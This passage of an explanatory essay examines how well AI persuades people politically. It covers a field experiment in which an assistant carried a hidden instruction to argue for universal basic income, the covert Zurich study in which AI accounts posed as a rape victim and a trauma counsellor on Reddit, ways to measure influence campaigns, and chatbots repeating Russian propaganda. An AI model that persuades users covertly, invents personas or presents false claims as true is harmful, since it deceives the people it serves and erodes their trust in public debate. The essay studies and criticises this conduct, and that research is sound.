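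Newer models are more persuasive than the two that Chen and colleagues tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. A more persuasive model lowers the cost per voter, but it doesn't make more people start a conversation.

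### An assistant with a hidden instruction

A company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention, so it could try stealth persuasion, slipping arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000.

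For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant. The researchers paid them to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and people who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- Stealth (1,422 people): the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
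- Control (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- Overt (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction, but in the final survey these people had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI. Everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

The researchers chose UBI because they expected it to be an easy test. Politicians seldom discuss it, so fewer people have firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on such a subject, then argue for UBI in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. A second model checked each insertion. If an insertion at the end of a reply seemed forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

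#### How many people it reached

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and, a week later, put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison stayed fair.

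By the end, the assistant had mentioned UBI to 60 per cent of the stealth group. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, even though the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

#### How far opinions moved

The final survey had three questions about UBI, which the researchers combined into one index. They compared the stealth group with the other two groups just before the last conversation, and the overt group with the control group just after it. The right-hand column shows the results for one of the questions, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, with answers counted as yes-or-no votes.

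| Treatment | Effect on the index | 95 per cent confidence interval | Effect on the yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 0.00 to 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points |

The stealth figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40 per cent of people who never came across UBI. It was statistically significant in the one-sided test that the researchers registered in advance, which counts only movement toward the assistant's side. It is borderline in a two-sided test, which allows for movement either way. The yes-or-no estimate is even less precise, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

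Every week during the treatment, the researchers also asked each participant one of the three questions. They found no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear sign of the growth we would expect if repeated mentions wore down people's resistance.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Some of the gap arises because many people in the stealth group never met the argument. If the instruction had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was:

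0.034 SD ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 SD

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. The assistant sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side, so Velez and colleagues also made a stricter calculation. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD among those who heard it because of the instruction. By either calculation, lack of exposure explains about a tenth of the gap or less.

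The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.018 SD. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level this requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 0.018 SD = 0.05 SD

An effect of 0.034 SD is smaller than that. If it is the true effect, an identical study would have only about an even chance of detecting it with a two-sided test. The experiment therefore can't reliably distinguish an effect close to zero from one twice the estimate, but either would be far below 0.36 SD.

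The people who did hear the argument from the stealth assistant heard much less of it. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The overt chatbot could also answer objections, while the stealth assistant made its point and moved on.

People whose conversations gave the assistant more openings to bring up UBI were not detectably more affected. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The top third went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but their opinions moved by similar amounts. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because a study of this size could not reliably detect the difference expected between the two groups. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations,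 so if all of them counted equally, each would add about 0.03 SD, and the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third.

The timing of the surveys also favoured the overt conversation. Participants answered within minutes of finishing it, but some had last heard the stealth argument weeks before. In the British study of 19 models, the effect faded to about 36 per cent of its original size in a month. If the overt conversation's effect had faded as much, it would have been 0.13 SD, about four times the stealth effect instead of ten. The researchers had planned to check this with another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

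The stealth effect also seems to have faded. It was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the seven days before it. But the researchers did not choose these groups at random, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else.

Demand effects could also have enlarged the gap. People in the overt group answered the same questions immediately before and after a chatbot argued with them, and they strongly agreed that it was trying to persuade them. People in the stealth group had much less reason to guess which answer the researchers wanted.

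#### When the users were already on the subject

In a side test before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They randomly gave it hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 SD further toward that view than the balanced version did. The difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 SD, too small to detect.

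The researchers present this as evidence that their method could change minds when the subject came up. But the social media instruction was much stronger than the one for UBI. It let the assistant argue throughout the conversation, told it not to volunteer any harms, and had it steer web searches toward favourable evidence. The larger effect may come from the stronger instruction as well as from the subject.

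The side test also casts some doubt on the researchers' conclusion that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect. The assistant was instructed never to reveal its aim, yet it had about half the effect of the overt conversation about UBI. A company may be able to hide its purpose and still persuade users if they are already talking about the relevant subject.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

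Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Their evidence is strong for a brief hidden argument about one policy over two months, but weaker for the other ways a company might use a chatbot to influence people.

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. UBI was a favourable subject, and the researchers paid people to use the assistant and then nudged them toward economic topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. A company that wanted to change views on abortion would have far fewer chances to do so, and would be arguing with people who had mostly made up their minds.

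Other features of the study limited the assistant's influence. Its makers limited it to one short mention per conversation and did not train it to persuade. Most participants never used the more capable of its two models. Participants had also agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and they answered a question about UBI every week, which may have made them stick to their earlier answers.

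A company could also promote a general political outlook across hundreds of subjects. Each answer might have a tiny effect, but the chatbot would have many more opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect such a slant more easily because it would alter so many answers. They also acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

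A company that made its assistant more forceful might lose users. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They also said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both 0.11 SD), but they trusted it about as much as the other groups did and sent a similar number of messages. Leaving an experimental assistant is also easier than leaving one that holds years of someone's work.

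#### Longer use and companion chatbots

The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant before the treatment and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The weekly surveys show no sign that the effect grew over the twelve weeks, but people may use a commercial assistant for several years, and the surveys don't show what would happen over that time.

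The experiment by Velez and colleagues is even less informative about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, because it tested a general assistant that people used for errands and research. Barnes expected an AI companion to influence its user about as much as an opinionated partner would. Chen and colleagues also think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and form parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments, like a fan's feelings for a celebrity) with them. Neither prediction comes from an experiment, and the result from Velez and colleagues isn't evidence for or against either.

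#### People who ask about politics themselves

A chatbot is most likely to persuade when a user asks a political question, because the user wants an answer and expects it to be about politics. Few conversations include such questions. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.51 per cent rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

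Although these shares are small, every 100 million conversations would include about 510,000 about elections and 10,000 requests for a recommendation. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to influence. That is probably true of most of them, but a person who asks a chatbot how to vote may well be undecided.

Two recent experiments on other kinds of advice give mixed evidence about whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own household budgets, and the AI usually recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. In *People prefer AI to human advice in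 multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. A chatbot that people find convincing may therefore have no effect on what they do.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Velez and colleagues told participants that they might come across persuasive information. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling users about the experiment. The Reddit forum has almost four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster whose view shifts can award the commenter a "delta". This was overt persuasion, since the comments argued openly, but the researchers hid that AI had written them.

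*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary of its results, describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their earlier posts. For the third version, the researchers trained GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 candidates, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before it went online.

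| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The team reported that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparisons between the AI versions are more reliable, because the researchers randomly assigned posts to each version. These results match the British study quite well. Personal information made little difference, and a model trained to imitate persuasive writing did worse than the generic one.

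The comparison with people is much weaker, because the human figure averages everyone who chose to comment, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, while the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts. The generic and personalised versions ranked in about the top 2 per cent of individual users, which suggests that the best human commenters did roughly as well. The AI could also invent relevant experiences, which may explain some of its success.

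The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete posts after a discussion that annoyed them, this would inflate the success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a rate of about 8 per cent. The comment count is probably higher because it includes follow-up replies and comments on the deleted posts.

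A delta is closer to ordinary life than an answer in a paid survey, because the post's author awards it without knowing that anyone is studying them. But the forum attracts people who are willing to reconsider and gives them a public way to show that they have. An author can also award a delta for one good point while keeping most of their original opinion. The researchers did not ask anyone weeks later whether the change had lasted.

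#### Why people condemned it

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible.

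The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them, and had not asked first. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the damage went beyond the people who read the comments, because members might no longer trust that they were debating other people.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the prompt for guessing users' characteristics falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university initially defended the project, calling its insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the lead researcher received a formal warning,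 and the team decided not to publish its results.

### What consent rules leave researchers able to measure

Researchers may sometimes study people without asking them first. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the conditions she would check:

- The study carries only the kind of risk that people face in daily life.
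- No other scientific method could answer the question.
- The knowledge is valuable enough to justify the missing consent.
- The researchers tell participants as soon as possible afterwards, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

Researchers working inside a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, which on Reddit means the moderators. Hurst would have required their approval and a proper explanation to users afterwards. She thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have prevented the study from being classed as low-risk, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it.

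Hiding a political instruction in a real company's chatbot would probably not meet these conditions. It might change how somebody votes, and telling them after the election could not undo the vote. Velez and colleagues' study also weakens the claim that no other method is available, because its participants consented to possible persuasion without being told the topic or direction.

That kind of consent can reduce the measured effect, because people who expect persuasion may resist it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, even a mild warning of political bias reduced a chatbot's effect by about 22 per cent. If the consent form had done the same here, the stealth effect without it would have been 0.034 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.044 SD, which is still small. Consent also limits who takes part, and the people who completed this study were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters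 in general.

Audits avoid the problem by testing the chatbot without users. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers shift politically. This can reveal a hidden instruction, but not how often users see the altered answers or whether they believe them.

Companies can measure how chatbots affect people in ordinary use, because they have the conversations and can change the chatbot for some users and not others. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Reddit study but thought companies were probably running many more unethical experiments with even less oversight (*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, 2025, reproduced by the AI Incident Database). It gave no examples, and called for laws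 to make experiments on the public more transparent. Without such laws, a company could learn how well covert persuasion works on its own users and never publish the results.

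## Estimating what a real campaign did to public opinion

A company that tests persuasion on its own users knows who received each message, but outsiders studying a real influence operation usually start late and have only a list of deleted accounts and some view counts. To judge what such records can show, it helps to divide a campaign's effect into four steps: someone makes the content, people see it, some of them come to believe it, and some people act on it.

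| Measure | Link it reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts or articles | Made | Whether anyone saw them |
| Views | Seen, roughly | Whether the viewers were real people who read the post |
| Likes, replies and reposts | Seen, by people who reacted | Whether those people already agreed |
| Breakout Scale | Seen, across communities and media | How many people saw it and what they concluded |
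| Repeated surveys | Believed | What caused any change |
| Votes, donations and signatures | Acted on | What caused any change |

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats platform metrics as intermediate variables. They are useful when they help estimate how people's behaviour differed from what it would probably have been without the campaign.

AI has most clearly changed the first link. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion. One of her examples is the Iranian operation's use of Claude for office work, including planning the Supreme Leader's funeral, which has little direct connection to changing readers' minds.

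ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch* reports that a pro-Russian site covered a wider range of topics after it began using AI. In a survey of 880 American adults, the site's AI-generated articles were about as persuasive as its earlier ones. AI seems to have helped the operators produce more without making each article more convincing.

### Views, engagement and the Breakout Scale

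Reach figures for the same campaign can differ enormously. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, discuss three for the fake accounts that the Russian agency ran around the 2016 US election:

- 288 million views, which Twitter counted over two and a half months
- 1.4 million direct interactions, such as likes and replies
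- 32 million Americans who could have seen at least one post in the eight months before the election, by the researchers' own estimate

The first figure counts the same person many times, and the second leaves out everyone who read a post without reacting. Even the third includes people who had one Russian post in their feed and may have scrolled past it.

Engagement counts are also a poor measure of persuasion because people often like posts they already agree with. CSIS's *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* examined about 9,000 posts from the feeds of 19 Bluesky accounts that behaved like known Iranian propaganda accounts. Posts that stoked Western divisions over the war with Iran did best, with an average of 150 reposts and 470 likes, and reached an estimated 293,666 users. But 61 per cent of Americans already disapproved of the war, so many of those likes may have come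 from people who already agreed. The researchers did not claim that the 19 accounts were connected with Iran. About 42 per cent of the posts in the data were reposts of other people's writing, and some of those people may have had no connection with Iran.

Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at the network analysis firm Graphika, designed the Breakout Scale to get around some of these difficulties. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) points out that even the people running an operation find its impact hard to measure, and that outside investigators often don't know its goal. He therefore based the scale's six categories on things anyone can check, such as whether a story has moved to another platform or into a newspaper. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* describes the scale as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the target audience's behaviour.

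This makes the scale useful for deciding which operations need attention quickly. It can't measure belief, because a false story would count as having crossed into another medium even if a newspaper repeated it only to debunk it. The scale can also underrate quiet operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds it appropriate for campaigns that need to go viral but limited for others. For example, an operator who used a chatbot to win over twenty officials in private conversations would barely register on it.

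### Why exposed people differ from everyone else

A natural next step is to survey people who saw a campaign and people who did not. If 80 per cent of those who saw its posts support its candidate, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, the posts might appear to have raised support by 40 points.

But people choose which accounts to follow, ranking systems show them more of what they respond to, and operators target likely sympathisers. If support in the two groups was already 80 and 40 per cent before the campaign, the posts may have had no effect. This is selection bias, where the process that determined who saw the posts also selected people with particular opinions.

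Asking the same people before and after the campaign removes much of the problem. If support rises from 80 to 82 per cent in the exposed group and from 40 to 41 per cent in the unexposed group, the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 point. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. For example, strong partisans may rally to their candidate as an election approaches, and the estimate would then include a change that would have happened anyway.

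### The Russian accounts of 2016

Eady and colleagues applied this before-and-after approach to the best-known case. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names, first in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them after the election how they had voted. For an eight-month period, the researchers collected every post from the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts in total, and used Twitter's own lists to find the ones from Russian accounts.

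One per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to Russian posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. Most exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

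Russian posts also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained this many posts per day:

| Source | Posts per day |
|---|---|
| National news organisations | 106 |
| American politicians | 35 |
| Russian accounts | 4 |

Eady and colleagues then compared changes in people's views with the number of Russian posts in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of posts and opinions on eight issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. Using their model, they estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent range from −1.15 to 0.78.

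The top of that range, 0.78 points, matters more than the middle for judging whether the tweets could have decided the election. Only about 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter, so an effect of that size among users would be about 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.16 points in the whole electorate. Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would have moved by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan (about 0.2 points) but less than his margin in Wisconsin (0.77), and he would have won the presidency without Michigan. If the effect was similar across states, the tweets are unlikely to have decided the election by changing the minds of people who saw them.

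The evidence on opinions is less precise. For 17 of 18 measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. But X's algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 SD in the 2023 feed experiment, so a change that would matter across a country could be too small for the researchers to rule out.

The study has other limits. The researchers knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which ones they read. Exposure to the posts was not randomized, and the estimates depend heavily on the few people whose feeds contained a great many of them. Most of those people could hardly have moved further toward Trump, so the result is weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study covers only Twitter posts, not Facebook or the hacking of politicians' emails. The campaign took place years before operators could have a language model write their posts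 or talk to their targets.

### What a small effect means among 10 million voters

The number of votes that a campaign moves depends on two shares:

votes moved = voters × share reached × share of those reached who change their vote

The table applies this to an election with 10 million voters.

| Campaign | Share reached | People reached | Share who change their vote (assumed) | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
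| Covert accounts on social media | 2% | 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 |
| A slanted assistant that half the voters use | 50% | 5,000,000 | 1% | 50,000 |

The 1 per cent is an assumption, because no study has measured that share for a real AI campaign, and it could be close to zero. The example shows only that an equally persuasive message changes 25 times as many votes when it reaches 25 times as many people. If every changed vote went from one of two candidates to the other, the covert accounts would change the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.04 percentage points, and the assistant would change it by 100,000 votes, or 1 percentage point.

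Half of all voters is a plausible audience for an assistant. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the European Union use ChatGPT each month, more than a third of the population. But some users would never encounter the assistant's hidden argument. In the eight-week stealth experiment, only 60 per cent of the treatment group came across the subject. If the same were true here, and the 1 per cent applied only to people who encountered the argument, the assistant would move 30,000 votes.

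### Designs that could find an effect

#### Random holdouts

In a holdout, a platform randomly withholds something from some users and compares them with the rest. A platform that discovered a covert campaign could hide the posts from a random half of users a week before removing them for everyone, and survey both halves. The experiment would not add any propaganda, but the platform would have to justify leaving the posts up for the other half. Similarly, a company that found a political slant in its chatbot's instructions could correct them for a random half of users first.

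Random assignment deals with selection bias, but small effects need enormous samples. If about half of voters support each candidate, a simple comparison needs this many people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect:

people per group = 3.92 ÷ (effect as a proportion)²

Detecting a one-point effect among users of the slanted assistant would take 3.92 ÷ 0.01² = 39,200 people per group. The covert accounts reach only 2 per cent of voters, so their average effect on the whole electorate is 0.02 points. Detecting that would take 98 million people per group, but the country has only 10 million voters. The platform would have to limit the comparison to the 200,000 people who saw the posts or would have seen them. To identify those people in the holdout, it must record what the ranking system would have shown everyone in that group.

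Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote greatly reduces the sample size needed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the earlier answer explains 81 per cent of the variation in the later one, and the required sample size falls from 39,200 to about 7,400.

#### Takedowns and staggered launches

Researchers can sometimes estimate a campaign's effect from a natural experiment, a change that somebody made for other reasons. When a platform deletes a network of fake accounts, people who had been seeing many of its posts stop seeing them. If the posts had been shifting their views, those views should start to change differently from the views of people who had seen few. The results are hard to interpret, though, because persuasion may last after the posts stop, and news about the platform's announcement can also change opinions.

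Staggered launches are often easier to interpret. Suppose a campaign begins in one region in March and in a similar region in April. If support for its cause rises by 1.5 points in the first region during March and by 1 point in the second, the estimated effect is half a point. But an operator may choose the dates to take advantage of local news, in which case support would have changed by different amounts in the two regions even without the campaign.

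In the closest real example, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured online conversation about 11 false stories that the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516 launched over a year and a half (interviewed in Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Each story accused the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife of an extravagant purchase, such as a yacht or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelensky before, so the researchers could compare the number of posts on X that used both words before and after the story's launch.

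In the week after a launch, the new story accounted for an average of about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelensky. Its share had been close to zero for weeks beforehand, so the jump is hard to explain by anything other than the campaign. But the figure counts posts rather than people, and it includes posts mocking the yacht story, which contain the same words as posts by people who believed it. Linvill thinks the operators wanted to change what people talked about more than what they thought. If so, they succeeded, but the study does not show whether anyone's opinion of Zelensky changed.

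#### Panels linked to exposure logs

Eady and colleagues surveyed a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, but had to reconstruct their feeds from the accounts they followed. A platform's own logs would record which posts appeared on each person's screen and for how long, and a chatbot company's logs would record the exact argument a user read. Surveying people every few weeks could then show whether their opinions changed soon after exposure or were already changing. This would reduce selection bias but not remove it, because people's own choices would still partly determine who was exposed.

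### Who can get the data

Platforms hold most of the records that these designs need. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to the records of services with at least 45 million monthly users there. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most large platforms, describes two routes. Researchers apply directly to the company for public posts. For anything else, a national regulator has to vet them first. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, which can include harm to elections.

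| Design | Main data and who holds them | Route under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Assignments and results, held by the platform | Vetted access, if the platform has already run the test |
| Takedown or staggered launch | Public posts, and private records of who saw them, held by the platform | Direct request for the posts, vetted access for the records |
| Panel linked to logs | Surveys held by researchers, logs held by the platform | Vetted access, or copies that participants donate |

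The right covers data that a company holds, so researchers can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment. Researchers have asked for results from the tests that platforms constantly run on their own features, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

So far, the vetted route has been of little practical use. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had not approved any. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five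 of the seven criteria.

Access to public posts has progressed further but is still patchy. The Commission has fined X for failing to meet its obligations. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out.

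On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has about four months to comply. After that, researchers could in principle request records that show how often ChatGPT's answers on a political subject changed and how many people saw them. They would still have to run a survey to learn what those people came to believe.

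### Effects that experiments on individuals miss

As with the feed experiments, comparing people who received a message with people who did not will miss any effect that reaches both groups. A campaign's influence can spread to the second group through friends, newspapers, politicians or chatbots.

A campaign can make a view look more popular than it is. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each post once about a proposal, and only 100 of them support it. An operator adds 100 fake accounts that each post ten times in favour. Supporters now appear to write 1,100 of the 2,000 posts, or 55 per cent, although no real member has changed their mind. Some opponents might then stay quiet, and a politician who reads the forum might conclude that the public wants the proposal. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix present, Linvill similarly says that propaganda can influence policymakers by misleading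 them about what other people believe.

Journalists and officials can also pass a story on or act on it themselves. ScienceBlog reports that members of the US Congress reshared the false claim about Zelensky's yachts. That doesn't show that the story changed anyone's vote on aid to Ukraine. But if it influenced even a few legislators, that could have larger consequences than persuading thousands of voters, and an ordinary opinion survey would almost certainly not include those legislators.

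A campaign may damage trust even if its messages persuade nobody. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. News reports that tens of millions of people were exposed can strengthen that belief, so investigators who publish reach figures without explaining them may add to the distrust. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some people to read about a campaign and then asking everyone in the study whether they trust the vote count.

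#### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Chatbots that search the web can repeat propaganda to people who never saw the original. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. A chatbot that does this spreads propaganda without the propagandist paying for it, but it is not a persuasion tool, because its operator has no belief to promote.

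In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index measured how often this happens under unfavourable conditions. Researchers looked for data voids, meaning subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news barely covers, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. The table covers 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims.

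| Result | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, share that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, share that flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

The headline figure of about 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that presented the claim as true, which was about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral.

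One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers in eight attempts, ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. A single test of a chatbot can therefore be badly misleading.

GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared as sources in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites had copied the material, though the sample was too small to tell.

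GDI deliberately chose subjects on which a chatbot would find little reliable information, so these rates don't apply to ordinary political questions. They also don't measure how many people ask a chatbot about Volnoye, or what those people believe afterwards. The companies could use their logs to find out how many people ask.
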